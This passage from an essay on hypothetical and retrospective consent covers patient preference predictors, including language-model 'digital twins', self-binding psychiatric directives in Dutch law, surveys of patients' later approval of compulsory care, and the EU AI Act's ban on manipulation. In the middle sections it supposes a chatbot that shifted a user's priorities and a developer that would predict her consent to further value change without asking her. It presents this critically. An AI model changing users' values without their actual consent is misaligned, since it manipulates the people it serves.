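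Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, proposed a patient preference predictor based on a survey of the general population. Respondents would answer 110 to 130 questions, mostly about themselves, including their age, religion, health and attitude to death. They would also say whether they would want treatment in various situations, each described by the patient's mental state, the burden of the treatment, its likely results and how long those would last.

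Statisticians would work out which characteristics go with which choices. If a 57-year-old woman with a college education were unconscious after a head injury, with almost no chance of communicating again, the predictor would estimate her wishes from those of similar people. Rid and Wendler would use it only when nobody knows what the patient wanted and it is unclear which treatment is medically best. The patient's family and doctors would still make the decision.

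Critics objected that S may be unlike other women of her age, and that respecting her means paying attention to her own values. Earp's group, which includes Rid and Wendler, therefore proposed a personalized version. Developers would further train a language model on text by or about a patient like S, such as her emails, social media posts and medical records. While she was well, she could also answer questionnaires or play games that made her choose between competing goods. Doctors could then use this "digital psychological twin" to predict what she would want, how sure she would be, and how much she would want her family involved.

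Ideally, S would have agreed in advance to the use of the predictor. If she hadn't, her relatives could agree for her, or doctors could use only what she had published, go ahead without consent, or not use the predictor. Earp and colleagues don't choose between these options, so doctors might have to predict her consent to the predictor too.

As of *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp's group was still working on a full prototype. *Patient preference predictors revisited* describes a "race" toward ever more personalized predictors, driven by the hypothesis that more detailed data and AI will bring predictions closer to what patients really want.

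### How well anyone can guess

Human surrogates, the relatives or friends who decide for a patient, set a low standard for predicting what the patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) discusses 16 studies that asked people what treatment they would want in imagined situations and asked their surrogates to predict the answers. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, surrogates predicted correctly about 68 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than those the law would appoint, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

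Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates, who knew the patient well, with a rule that is based on what most Americans want and ignores everything about the individual. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 percent chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and doesn't want it otherwise. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and surrogates 78.4 percent. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that these scenarios were easier than most.

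*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their hearts stopped. Its models were correct up to 70.6 percent of the time and did better than people's own partners. That accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what share of people gave the more common answer. If 65 percent wanted resuscitation, for example, a program that always predicted "yes" would be right 65 percent of the time.

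Language models have had mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-4 some of a patient's choices between cancer treatments and had it predict others. It was right 53 percent of the time with five examples, little better than chance, and about 70 percent of the time with 28. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, GPT-4 predicted choices between donor kidneys, and its accuracy rose from 75.5 percent with one example to 80 percent with five. Both studies used synthetic patients based on real patients' answers, and real people may be less consistent.

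*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested how well language models predict people's moral choices about which patient should receive a kidney. Seeing 20 of a respondent's decisions hardly improved the models' predictions of that person's other decisions. A much simpler program trained on the same examples got up to 82 percent right, so the examples contained enough information that the language models failed to use. The language models in all three studies are now old, and current ones may do better.

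Nobody could fully check even a better model's prediction for S. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that she can't confirm it now, and that if she recovered, her illness might have changed her answer. Researchers can test predictors on healthy people's answers about imagined illnesses, but those answers may change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. A model that correctly predicted what S wanted for her future self might therefore still be wrong about what she would want by then.

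### When "she would have agreed" counts

Philosophers have debated, mostly in the context of politics, whether even a correct prediction of consent entitles anyone to act on it. John Rawls defended his principles of justice by arguing that people would choose them if they didn't know their own talents or tastes. Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), replied that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all."

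His example is a poker game in which the players discover, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is a card short. The player who is about to win refuses to start again. The others may say that he would have agreed to a fresh deal if asked beforehand. But their real argument is that a fresh deal is fair, and the agreement he never made adds nothing to that argument. In another example, a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. A court can't use the fact that he would have sold it on Monday to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

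Dworkin makes an exception for a man whom a doctor finds unconscious and bleeding. If the man would have agreed to a transfusion, that helps justify giving him one, even if he later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns the doctor. He already leaned toward the transfusion when the doctor decided, so he lost nothing by not being consulted.

In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) tries to explain why such exceptions exist. One objection he considers is that hypothetical consent is as useless as hypothetical water is to a thirsty person. Another is that it adds no justification of its own. If an unconscious woman would agree to a transfusion because she wants to live, then her wish to live seems to justify the transfusion directly.

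Enoch replies to the second objection that the patient might agree for many reasons, such as fear of death, blind trust in doctors or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor doesn't need to know which. It may be enough that she would agree, whatever her reason.

Enoch replies to the first that it depends on why we want consent. Sometimes we want it because treating a person in ways that conflict with her deepest commitments would alienate her from her own life. He compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if they were awake. One is a Christian Scientist whose faith, in his example, forbids it. The other is afraid of needles and wishes he weren't. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the second patient, but that treating the first would be an assault on her self, even if she would be happy about it afterward.

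At other times we want consent because the decision belongs to the person, a concern Enoch calls sovereignty. He imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, refuses to pass him the salt. No deep commitment of his is at stake, but the decision is his if he insists, and it doesn't matter what he would have decided in other circumstances. Relying on hypothetical consent can therefore sometimes protect people from alienation, but it can't respect their sovereignty.

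The case for using a predictor for S is fairly good. She can't decide for herself, and a model trained on her writing might pick up a religious commitment that a national survey would miss. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, object that respecting her autonomy requires more than accurate prediction. It also requires understanding her reasons through knowing her as a person. Earp and colleagues think this holds software to a higher standard than relatives. If S had told her husband that she would want tube feeding, he could report this without knowing why, and few people would accuse him of disrespecting her. Earp and colleagues seem right about a choice like this one, because the feeding would be the same whatever her reason for wanting it.

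### Whether she would want her values changed

Suppose the company behind Joan's chatbot trains a model on her emails. The model predicts that she would say yes if someone offered to help her care less about promotion. Even if the prediction is correct, her case differs from S's in several ways.

Joan is at her keyboard, so the company could ask her. Enoch's concern about sovereignty applies fully, and predicting her consent can't address it. He credits the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil with the example of an absent colleague who would lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your borrowing it without asking. Joan may feel the same way about her ambitions.

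Dworkin's exception doesn't cover Joan either. The bleeding man lost nothing by not being consulted, but Joan would lose something even if she would have said yes. If the company had asked, she could have chosen her sister over the chatbot, ruled out certain methods or set an end date.

It is also harder to show that the change would fit Joan's deepest commitments. When a model predicts S's choice of treatment, it takes her values as given and works out what they favor. But promotion has been Joan's main goal since her twenties, so the chatbot would be working against one of the commitments that hypothetical consent is supposed to protect. To justify this, the model would have to find that she also wants to be rid of her ambition, as Enoch's other patient wants to be rid of his fear of needles. Her complaints about late nights don't establish that, since many ambitious people make the same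 complaint, sometimes with pride.

Her emails are also poor evidence because the chatbot helped write them. If a model were trained on the last six months of them, its predictions would partly reflect the chatbot's attitude to work rather than Joan's. Earp's group would let patients exclude old posts that no longer reflect their values, and Joan would need to do the same with her recent emails.

A model might also correctly predict an answer that Joan wouldn't stand by. Enoch imagines an unconscious, devout Christian Scientist who, if conscious, would have given in to fear of death and accepted a transfusion. He isn't sure what doctors should do. Joan might say yes at midnight after a bad performance review, but her answer would reflect her mood that night more than what she wants from her life.

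Enoch could set the patient's reasons aside because they all led to the same transfusion, but Joan's reasons affect what she would be agreeing to. If she would say yes because she is exhausted, she may need a vacation. If she would say yes because she misses her sister, she may want to care more about her family without caring any less about work.

The model would also have to predict the four limits of her invitation: who, what, how and until when. If it predicts each one correctly 80 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right only 41 percent of the time.

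An accuracy of 80 percent can also be misleading because the model may still be wrong about half the people it selects. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 users would want help caring less about work, and that the model is right about 80 percent of them and 80 percent of everyone else. It will select 160 people who would want the help and 160 who would have refused it. In S's case, doctors risk a mistake whether they continue feeding or stop, but the company can avoid most of its mistakes by asking users or leaving them alone.

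The company also has an interest in the answer. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had experience making decisions for patients. Most supported the idea of a predictor, but a common concern was that someone might use it to deny expensive care. A hospital that saves money whenever the predictor recommends stopping treatment has a reason to trust it too readily. Joan's chatbot earns better ratings from relaxed users, so its developer has a similar reason to believe that she would agree. The developer could make that answer more likely without falsifying anything, by lowering the level of confidence it requires or wording the imagined question more attractively.

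Having an independent organization run the model would remove the conflict of interest, but any organization that could reach Joan could ask for her consent instead of predicting it.

Predictions may be more useful for drafting a question. Earp and colleagues mention a proposal to have a predictor fill in a patient's written instructions while she is still well, so that she can correct and approve them. A model could similarly suggest to Joan that she might like help with her priorities. She could at least refuse the suggestion. If she accepted, she would only be consenting to an offer, and the offer would be suspect if the system making it benefited from her acceptance.

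### Agreement before and after persuasion

A model might predict that Joan would say no today but yes after an hour's conversation with the chatbot. This is a prediction about whether the chatbot can persuade her, and it shouldn't count as consent to the conversation or to the change.

Predicting consent that a person never gave can be mistaken for a legitimate use of hypothetical consent. Enoch describes someone about to cross an unstable bridge. You don't share a language with him, so you physically hold him back until an interpreter arrives. This may be permissible because he would change his plans if he knew the bridge was unstable. To imagine his consent, you add one fact he was missing and leave his aims unchanged.

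Telling Joan how few people in her firm get promoted would also give her a fact she lacks, but persuading her that rank is shallow to want would change the standard she uses to decide. A system that is persuasive enough could accurately predict that she would eventually agree to almost anything, including becoming more ambitious than ever.

Rawls recognized this problem when he discussed paternalism in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined two people with different religious or philosophical beliefs, and a psychological process that could convert each to the other's view. Both would sincerely accept their new beliefs afterward, but Rawls held that we may not impose the process on them. Predictions of later acceptance would be correct in both cases, but they would support opposite conversions, so they can't show that either is an improvement.

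Predicted consent therefore counts only if the model predicts what Joan would say now, with accurate information, before the influence begins. A prediction that she will be glad later is a prediction of retrospective approval, and it has the same weaknesses as actual retrospective approval.

### Children, who can't invite their education

Most people nonetheless make one large exception, for children. Parents and teachers try to make them honest, patient and fond of reading without waiting to be invited. A five-year-old can't ask to become a particular kind of adult, because she doesn't yet understand the alternatives.

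In his 1972 essay "Paternalism", the philosopher Gerald Dworkin justified parents' restrictions on a child as a wager that she will later see that they were wise. He called this "future-oriented consent", because it depends on what the child will come to welcome rather than what she welcomes now. Parents who make a reluctant child learn to read are betting that she will be glad of it at twenty.

This is a prediction of agreement after influence, which was a poor justification for changing Joan. But a young child has few settled values for her parents to override, and she can't yet judge most of what they are deciding. A no-influence baseline also makes little sense for a child, because if nobody taught her anything, neglect would shape her instead.

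The obvious objection is that schooling helps produce the consent that is supposed to justify it. A girl raised to love the violin will probably thank her parents for the lessons, but she might have thanked them for sparing her the lessons if they had raised her to think music a waste of time. Children taught by a sect never to question its leaders are likely to be grateful as adults too, so if later gratitude were enough to justify an upbringing, the most thorough indoctrination would be the easiest kind to justify.

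Joel Feinberg's 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future" proposes a limit on what parents may do. He argued that a child has some rights she can't use until she is an adult, such as the right to choose her own religion or career. Adults must hold these rights in trust for her, and they can violate them in advance by closing off her choices while she is young. He discussed Amish families who wanted to end their children's formal schooling early, and objected that an education that prepares a child for only one way of life permanently closes off the others.

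On this view, we should ask both whether the adult approves of her upbringing and whether it left her able to reject it. A woman who has met people outside her parents' faith, and could support herself if she left, gives better evidence when she says she is glad she stayed. Her upbringing still partly produced her approval, but didn't guarantee it.

Feinberg's standard can't be neutral between ways of life. A child who practices the violin has less time for other things, and a school that teaches children to examine every belief makes it harder for them to hold a faith without question. Feinberg also recognized that parents help create the interests by which a child will later judge her parents. He answered that a child has her own temperament from the start and gradually takes a larger part in shaping herself, so parents can respond to the person she is becoming.

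As a child grows, there is less need to predict her consent. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after eighth grade. Justice William Douglas, dissenting in part, argued that the courts should hear from the children themselves, who were 14 and 15. They might have repeated what their parents had taught them to say, but they could also have given an unexpected answer. Adults who predict the consent of children that age need a good reason for not asking them. A company that wants to educate its adult users without telling them has a much weaker case than the parents in *Yoder*, because nobody else may choose an adult's education.

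## Psychiatric treatment requested in advance or approved afterwards

Psychiatrists sometimes treat adults who are refusing treatment. *De stijging van verplichte zorg in de ggz* (Moinat, 2026), a set of questions to the Dutch health minister, quotes inspectorate figures of 13,722 people under compulsory mental health care in the Netherlands in 2025, about 5 percent more than in 2024. Doctors can defend such treatment by pointing out that the patient asked for it while she was well. They can also defend it by saying they expect her to approve of it once she has recovered, a bet that parents also make about their children.

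Marieke, a hypothetical teacher in Utrecht, has bipolar disorder, which brings episodes of mania and depression. In her last two manic episodes she slept three hours a night, stopped taking her lithium, gave most of her savings to strangers and insisted that she had never felt better. Now that she is well, she wants her doctors to treat her early next time, whatever she says then.

### Agreeing now to be overruled later

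Marieke can try to arrange this with a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, this differs from an ordinary advance directive because she would consent beforehand to involuntary admission or treatment and could not revoke her consent in the kind of crisis it covers.

The Netherlands has had legal rules for these directives since 2008 and rewrote them in 2020. Under the act, published in the government's Officiële bekendmakingen, Marieke must be at least sixteen and able to judge her own interests in the matter. She and the clinician in charge of her care write the directive together. They specify when she must receive compulsory care to prevent serious harm, what care doctors may then give, how long it may last and what will end it. They also state how long the directive remains valid and which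 relatives to contact. Marieke's directive might say that if she sleeps less than four hours a night for three nights in a row and stops taking her lithium, she should go into hospital for up to three weeks and restart it, and that someone should call her sister.

An independent doctor or another approved expert then certifies that she can judge her interests. She, the clinician and the hospital's medical director sign the directive, and the director sends copies to the public prosecutor and others. She can change or withdraw it later, but only through the same procedure. If she tries to withdraw it while manic, an independent expert would first have to find her capable of that decision.

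The directive alone does not allow anyone to treat Marieke. When the warning signs appear, the medical director can ask the prosecutor to seek a court order. A psychiatrist who has not treated her in the past year examines her. The prosecutor has up to four weeks to decide whether she meets the criteria for compulsory care, and then sends the judge a petition with the directive attached. The judge hears Marieke, unless she is unable or unwilling to speak, and gives her lawyer a chance to respond. The judge must rule within three working days, compared with three weeks for most other petitions. A first order lasts at most six months, and she cannot appeal it.

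Authorization for treatment under a self-binding directive can take too long when an illness becomes severe within days. A comparison of three countries, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, notes that authorization can take more than four weeks. In a Dutch study with the same main title, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven people who had a directive, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. A nurse practitioner recalled a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that the patient should be treated at once, but the order did not come within three days. When a crisis develops faster, the mayor can impose an emergency measure, and the directive may then play little part. Few people have signed a directive, and Dutch doctors rarely give compulsory care on the basis of one.

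Van Melle and colleagues support a procedure in which the patient's trusted person and psychiatrist apply together and a judge decides within 24 hours. The government's draft bill, *wijziging van de Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg* on Internetconsultatie.nl, would instead let a clinician start treatment as soon as the prosecutor had filed the petition and continue until the judge ruled or the three working days ran out. The government has consulted organizations on the bill, according to a document in Officiële bekendmakingen.

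Some people in the Dutch interviews valued their directives because doctors could step in before the person became dangerous. It is unclear how far the act permits this. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* lists what a judge must find: a mental disorder, a resulting risk of harm, and compulsory care that is necessary, likely to work and proportionate. The judge applies these criteria even when there is a directive. Marieke's directive could help to meet them by showing that three bad nights usually lead to something much worse.

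The act also gives her less power to refuse treatment than to request it. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* explains that a Dutch patient can refuse psychiatric treatment in advance, but doctors can override the refusal if she meets the criteria for compulsory care. If the law simply deferred to what Marieke decides when she is well, it would bind doctors to her refusals too. In practice, her request mostly supports treatment that must already be justified on other grounds.

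### What people with bipolar disorder think of the idea

In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021), Gergel, Das and colleagues analyzed a survey that the charity Bipolar UK distributed in late 2017. Of 932 people who reported a professional diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 719 (77 percent) thought a self-binding statement was definitely or probably a good idea. Another 13 percent were undecided and 10 percent were against it.

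The researchers analyzed the reasons given by 565 people, 82 percent of whom were in favor. That share is higher than among all participants, partly because undecided people seldom gave a reason. Almost nine in ten supporters said that illness distorts their thinking. One described wanting to die when depressed but not at other times, and did not want a refusal made while depressed to be final. Only 13 percent of supporters mentioned practical benefits, such as getting treatment sooner or reducing the risk of suicide.

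About half of the 65 opponents had practical worries, such as changing their minds and forgetting to update the plan. Forty percent said their thinking during an episode was still valid, and as many objected that overruling them would be disrespectful or violate their rights. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote. Another enjoyed being manic and got a lot done, but expected a psychiatrist to press for treatment of mania as well as depression. A few worried instead that a rigid plan would stop doctors from giving them the care they needed.

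These last objections reveal an ambiguity in the question, which was whether a person's advance care plan should be respected "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness." A person could use such a plan to refuse hospital or to request it. The 77 percent therefore favored letting their well selves decide, but we can't tell how many would have asked for forced treatment. The question also began with the statement that some people think the idea is a good one, which may have encouraged agreement.

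Fewer than 6 percent of the 20,134 people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, and people interested in planning ahead were probably more likely to do so. But many respondents had relevant experience. Of the 565 who explained their answers, 62 percent had been in hospital for their mental health and 34 percent had been detained involuntarily. Supporters reported detention somewhat more often than opponents did, 36 percent against 25 percent, so being detained doesn't seem to have put most people off the idea.

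Gergel and colleagues see the results as a challenge to the United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which wants to abolish involuntary treatment but also defends everyone's right to plan ahead. If Marieke plans to have her refusal overruled, the committee can't fully respect both her plan and her refusal. According to Ruhr University Bochum (2023), a European research team concluded that the benefits of self-binding directives clearly outweigh the risks. Van Melle's group go further and suggest that critics' fundamental objections, such as the impossibility of changing one's mind, do not apply in practice, because nobody they interviewed raised them. But the patients they interviewed all had a directive, and people who object to the whole idea are unlikely to sign one.

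### The "thank you" theory

Most people who receive compulsory care have never asked for it. In his 1975 book *Mental Health and Law*, the American psychiatrist Alan Stone argued that treating some of them was justified because they would later be grateful. Under his proposal, which he called the "thank you" theory of civil commitment, a court would first decide whether the person has a severe mental illness that psychiatrists can diagnose reliably, whether she will suffer greatly in the near future without treatment, whether an effective treatment is available, whether the illness impairs her ability to decide about that treatment, and whether a reasonable person would accept it.

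Stone's theory requires more than a patient's later thanks. A hospital that only locks people up would fail the third question, even if its patients later thanked the staff. And since a judge must decide before the patient can thank anyone, Stone's argument relies on a prediction of later approval, which was a poor justification for changing Joan's priorities. If the answers to his five questions are all yes, there is already a good case for treating the patient, and it is unclear how much the expected thanks add to it.

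The prediction can at least be tested. If most patients still condemned their treatment after recovering, it would be hard to claim that doctors had done what the patients would have wanted.

### What patients said afterwards

Kane and colleagues' early study, *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, began with 75 involuntary patients. The researchers picked out 35 who strongly objected to some aspect of their commitment and interviewed them again before discharge, when patients have an obvious reason to agree with the people who decide when they can leave.

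Later researchers waited longer to follow up with patients. A 1999 American study, which describes Kane's work, included both voluntary and involuntary patients. Stefan Priebe and colleagues followed involuntary patients in England and then in eleven European countries. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* is a later analysis of ten countries from the same European project, so its result is not independent of the eleven-country study's.

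| Study | When patients answered | How many answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1999 | 4 to 8 weeks after discharge | 267 of 433 | 52% of those who had denied needing hospital now said they had needed it |
| England, 2009 | 1 year after admission | About half of 778 | 40% thought their admission was justified |
| Eleven European countries, 2010 | 3 months after admission | 1,613 of 2,326 | 46% to 86%, depending on the country, thought it was right |
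| Ten European countries, 2016 | 3 months after admission | 1,353 of about 2,030 | 63% approved of it |

In the eleven-country study, approval was lower after one month, at 39 to 71 percent. That fits the idea that patients come to approve as they recover, but some who disapproved may also have dropped out in between.

The missing patients could change the results considerably. In the ten-country analysis, 847 people approved and 506 did not. Approval would have been about 42 percent if everyone the researchers failed to interview had disapproved, and about 75 percent if they had all approved. Other patients never entered the studies. The English researchers recruited only about half of eligible patients, and *Coerced Hospital Admission and Symptom Change*, which describes the European project's methods, notes that patients had to be able to give informed consent to take part. This requirement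 was ethically right, but it probably excluded some of the most severely ill patients.

In the ten-country analysis, 58 percent of patients who had received forced medication later considered their admission justified, compared with 65 percent of the others, and the difference remained after statistical adjustment. There was no significant difference for restraint or seclusion. The medication may not have caused the lower approval, because doctors may have forced it on patients who were more hostile to treatment from the start. Women and people with schizophrenia or another psychotic disorder also approved less often.

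For a 2009 study in England, Gareth Owen and colleagues interviewed inpatients who had lacked the capacity to decide about their treatment at admission, then interviewed them again after about a month. About four in five of those who had regained capacity approved of the decisions doctors had made for them, compared with fewer than half of those who still lacked it. This is the best support for Stone among these studies, because it separates people who could judge their treatment from people who couldn't. But only a few dozen patients had regained capacity, and the results leave out anyone who did not give a second interview.

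Patients who later accept that they needed to be in hospital are not always glad that they were admitted. In the American study, patients who came to believe that they had needed hospital still felt as coerced as before and did not seem grateful. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, a South African study from 2023, found that two-thirds of patients recognized at discharge that they had needed to be in hospital, but only a little more than a third were pleased that they had been admitted. In a Japanese web survey, *The recognition and expectations of ex-inpatients of mental health services*, the 45 people whom a prefectural governor had ordered into hospital viewed such orders less favorably than other respondents did.

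A patient can think that she needed treatment and that the doctors were right to give it, but also that they treated her badly. If asked whether she was grateful, she might answer yes or no depending on which of these she had in mind.

### Whether the treatment produced the approval

One reason to take a recovered patient's approval seriously is what she knows. She remembers some of what the illness was like, she has been through the hospital, and she can see how her life is now. Her doctor hasn't been through the illness or the hospital stay, and she couldn't see her present life while she was ill. Patients in the American study also changed their minds mostly in one direction. About half of those who had denied needing hospital later changed their minds, compared with only 5 percent of those who had thought they needed it. Treatment doesn't seem to force people into agreement, since more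 than a third of those interviewed in the ten European countries disapproved.

The objection is that treatment can change the person who will judge it. Doctors give an objecting patient drugs that affect her mood and thinking, and staff explain to her for weeks that she was ill. If she then says they were right, she may have recovered her judgment or adopted theirs. Her sincerity doesn't show which happened, since Rawls's two converts would have been sincere too. A hospital could therefore get perfect retrospective approval in a survey by making every patient contented, whether or not it had restored their judgment.

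Psychiatrists usually cite insight to explain which patients approve, but this does not settle the question. In KwaZulu-Natal, patients with good insight were more likely to be relieved and pleased about their admission, and those with poor insight were more likely to be angry. Insight in the psychiatric sense includes recognizing that one is ill and needs treatment, and a patient who thinks she needed treatment will tend to approve of having received it. *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions*, a review, reports that insight was also the best indicator of capacity among psychotic inpatients in Owen's studies. Standard tests of capacity assess, among other things, whether patients appreciate that they have a disorder and that treatment might help. So even Owen's comparison may partly separate patients by whether they agree with their doctors.

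Doctors may be tempted to judge patients' opinions of their treatment by different standards, taking thanks as a sign of recovery and complaints as a symptom. A doctor who does this can never learn from a patient that the treatment was a mistake. To avoid this, someone outside the treating team should test whether a patient understands her situation before asking what she thinks of the treatment. If she can describe her illness, the alternatives and what the drugs did for her, and still says the doctors were wrong, her answer is the kind of evidence that surveys of patients' opinions are meant to collect.

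The objection that treatment produced the patient's approval has limits, because the treatment may have done so by curing her. A surgeon who removes a cataract likewise gives her patient the sight with which he inspects the result. We still accept his opinion, partly because he can check what he sees against what other people see and can remember how he saw before the cataract. A psychiatric patient could make a similar check if she knew what she had wanted before she became ill.

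### What asking beforehand adds

Marieke's directive provides part of that check. She wrote it before the treatment had affected her, so the treatment can't have produced her wish to receive it. If she later approves because she still has her savings and her job, she is applying a standard that she chose before anyone treated her. That makes her approval much better evidence than it would be if she had discovered only in hospital that she cared about them. On Mele's view of arranged changes, her request would also weigh against treating the result as simply imposed on her by others.

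However, the directive may not be fully independent of earlier treatment. Marieke has been in hospital twice, and her ideas about what mania does to her come partly from the people who treated her. The clinician who helps her write the directive may also be the one who treats her under it. If he suggested the directive, she has agreed to an offer. If he got her to ask for it so that he could treat her sooner, her request is an induced one. The independent expert certifies that she can judge her interests, but does not establish whose idea the directive was.

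Relatives can have too much influence as well. In the British survey, one person who rejected the idea described a very controlling family and feared being committed to a plan forever. A Dutch psychologist described a patient with an intellectual disability whose partner did not have one. The psychologist thought the partner and the professionals should check each other's influence on the patient's directive.

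A request also can't show that the person understood what she was choosing. Someone who signs after one episode may not know what it is like to have nurses hold her down for an injection. One Dutch patient said that she learned more each time she fell ill, and could eventually specify which drugs she did and didn't like. Another asked in his directive for biperiden to treat psychosis. Biperiden is usually given for the side effects of antipsychotics and isn't one itself, so his doctors most likely withheld it on professional grounds, and he was bitter about it. They may have been right medically, but someone should have told him before he signed that they wouldn't follow that instruction.

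A request also cannot show that the treatment did what the patient wanted. One woman had asked for medication as soon as she was admitted, but the outpatient team told the ward about her directive a week late. She could reasonably say that the hospital had failed her by her own standard, even if she was well by the summer. It can also be hard to decide when to start treatment. A patient whose directive allowed "a bit of excitement" said it was hard to tell where that ended and early mania began. Another recalled that staff found nothing wrong with her the day before her sister rang to say, correctly, that she was getting ill.

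It would help to ask a recovered patient whether the doctors did what she had asked for, and whether she still thinks it was the right thing to ask for. Someone else can check her first answer against her advance directive and the hospital's records, but only she can answer the second question, and the treatment may have influenced her answer.

### When the request and the later verdict disagree

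Suppose first that Marieke asked for the treatment and approves of it afterwards. Her two judgments then support each other. The earlier one should carry more weight in deciding whether doctors could overrule her refusal, because she made it before they influenced her. The later one is better evidence of how the treatment went. If they gave her a drug that her directive had ruled out, they aren't excused because she is glad to be well, though she may forgive them.

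Now suppose that she asked for the treatment and, once fully recovered, regrets it. Three weeks in a locked ward were far worse than she had imagined, and she would rather have lost the money. If the doctors followed her directive and the court's order, she has little ground to say that they wronged her, because they relied on the best available statement of her wishes. But her regret should decide what happens next time. She now knows what the ward is like, which she didn't when she signed, and the treatment didn't obviously push her towards regretting it. She can withdraw the directive, provided she can still show that she is able to judge her interests. Regret that she voices during the episode is different, because she wrote the directive to deal with that.

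The third combination is the one Stone had in mind. Suppose Pieter, who has never made a plan, becomes psychotic in January, stops eating because he believes his food is poisoned, and fights the people who take him to hospital. By spring he says they were right. His approval can't have authorized them in January, because he hadn't given it yet. Their justification then had to be the danger he was in, his inability to weigh it, and the prospects of treating him. The best guide to whether they also served his own ends is what he cared about before he fell ill, as far as he or his friends can establish it. His approval in spring is useful evidence of this, especially if he gives it to someone outside the hospital and can point to things he had always wanted, such as seeing his daughter.

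His doctors could test how much he means his thanks by asking whether he would like to sign a directive for next time. If he says yes, he is requesting treatment in advance, and the next treatment will have a better basis than the last. If he says that they were right but he would never sign a directive, he may think that he needed treatment and still reject the way he got it, or he may have been trying to please them. One supporter in the British survey, looking back at an earlier detention, similarly now agreed with letting the well self decide, despite having held very different views at the time.

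If Pieter neither asked for treatment nor approves of it once he has regained capacity, his judgment should carry most weight on whether it was good for him, because he made no earlier statement that conflicts with it. Doctors can still be right that he would have died or that he was about to hurt someone, and those reasons don't depend on his agreement. But they can't justify the treatment by his later approval, because he didn't give it. They need independent evidence before they attribute his disapproval to illness, and they should take that disapproval into account if he becomes ill again.

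### Treatment that gives people back their old preferences

Marieke asks her doctors to protect a standard she already has, whereas Ruth asked a coach to change one she had used for twenty years. When Marieke is well, she wants to keep her savings and her job, but in a manic episode she is willing to give both up. If treatment works, she wants to keep them again. Her values when she approves of the treatment in the summer are then much the same as when she signed in the winter, so there is less reason to worry that the treatment created the values that led her to approve of it. High approval among psychiatric patients therefore does little to support Joan's chatbot, which left Joan with a standard she had never had before and whose good ratings depended on that standard.

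Episodes of bipolar disorder also usually end without treatment, though they can do great damage first. In the no-influence baseline, Marieke would therefore probably have become well enough to judge her episode eventually, but with less money and perhaps without her job. If people who recover without treatment generally say they wish someone had stopped them, treatment can't have produced that wish.

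Dutch law partly reflects this idea of restoration, since one permitted purpose of compulsory care is to help a person regain as much autonomy as possible. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* describes how the act treats coercion as a possible means of restoring autonomy as well as of preventing harm. But a person who regains the ability to choose may not choose what she chose before. After her third episode, Marieke might decide that teaching makes her ill and leave it for good. If she is well when she decides this, her doctors have no reason to treat the decision as a sign of relapse just because it departs from her old plans.

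Some patients have no clear earlier standard to restore. A nineteen-year-old who becomes psychotic before she has settled on a career or a faith may form her adult values during years of treatment. A man who has been ill since his twenties may have little in common at fifty with the student he was. The respondent who enjoyed being manic did not regard those months as an interruption of real life. Treating the mania would take away something that person valued, and a psychiatrist who called the treatment restoration would be siding with one of the person's points of view against another.

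## The EU's ban on manipulative AI and its exception for therapy

Dutch law sets out in detail when doctors may overrule Marieke and what difference her earlier request makes. The European Union's rules on software that influences people are much less detailed. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act, a 2024 law on AI systems sold or used in the EU, bans some kinds of manipulation. Authorities can fine a company that breaks the ban up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The article doesn't mention consent, but consent still affects how the ban applies.

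The ban took effect on February 2, 2025. Two days later the European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on how to interpret it. The Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) explains that the guidelines are non-binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

### From the technique to the harm

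A company that supplies or uses an AI system breaks Article 5(1)(a) only if the system meets four conditions. It must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must materially distort someone's behavior, or be intended to. It must do so by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a decision they otherwise would not have made. That decision must cause significant harm to them or to others, or be reasonably likely to.

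Subliminal techniques work without a person's awareness, as when images flash by too quickly to notice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. Manipulative techniques undermine free choice, often by exploiting someone's biases or weaknesses. A person may notice a manipulative technique and still be unable to resist it, according to *Recital 29* in the AI Act's preamble.

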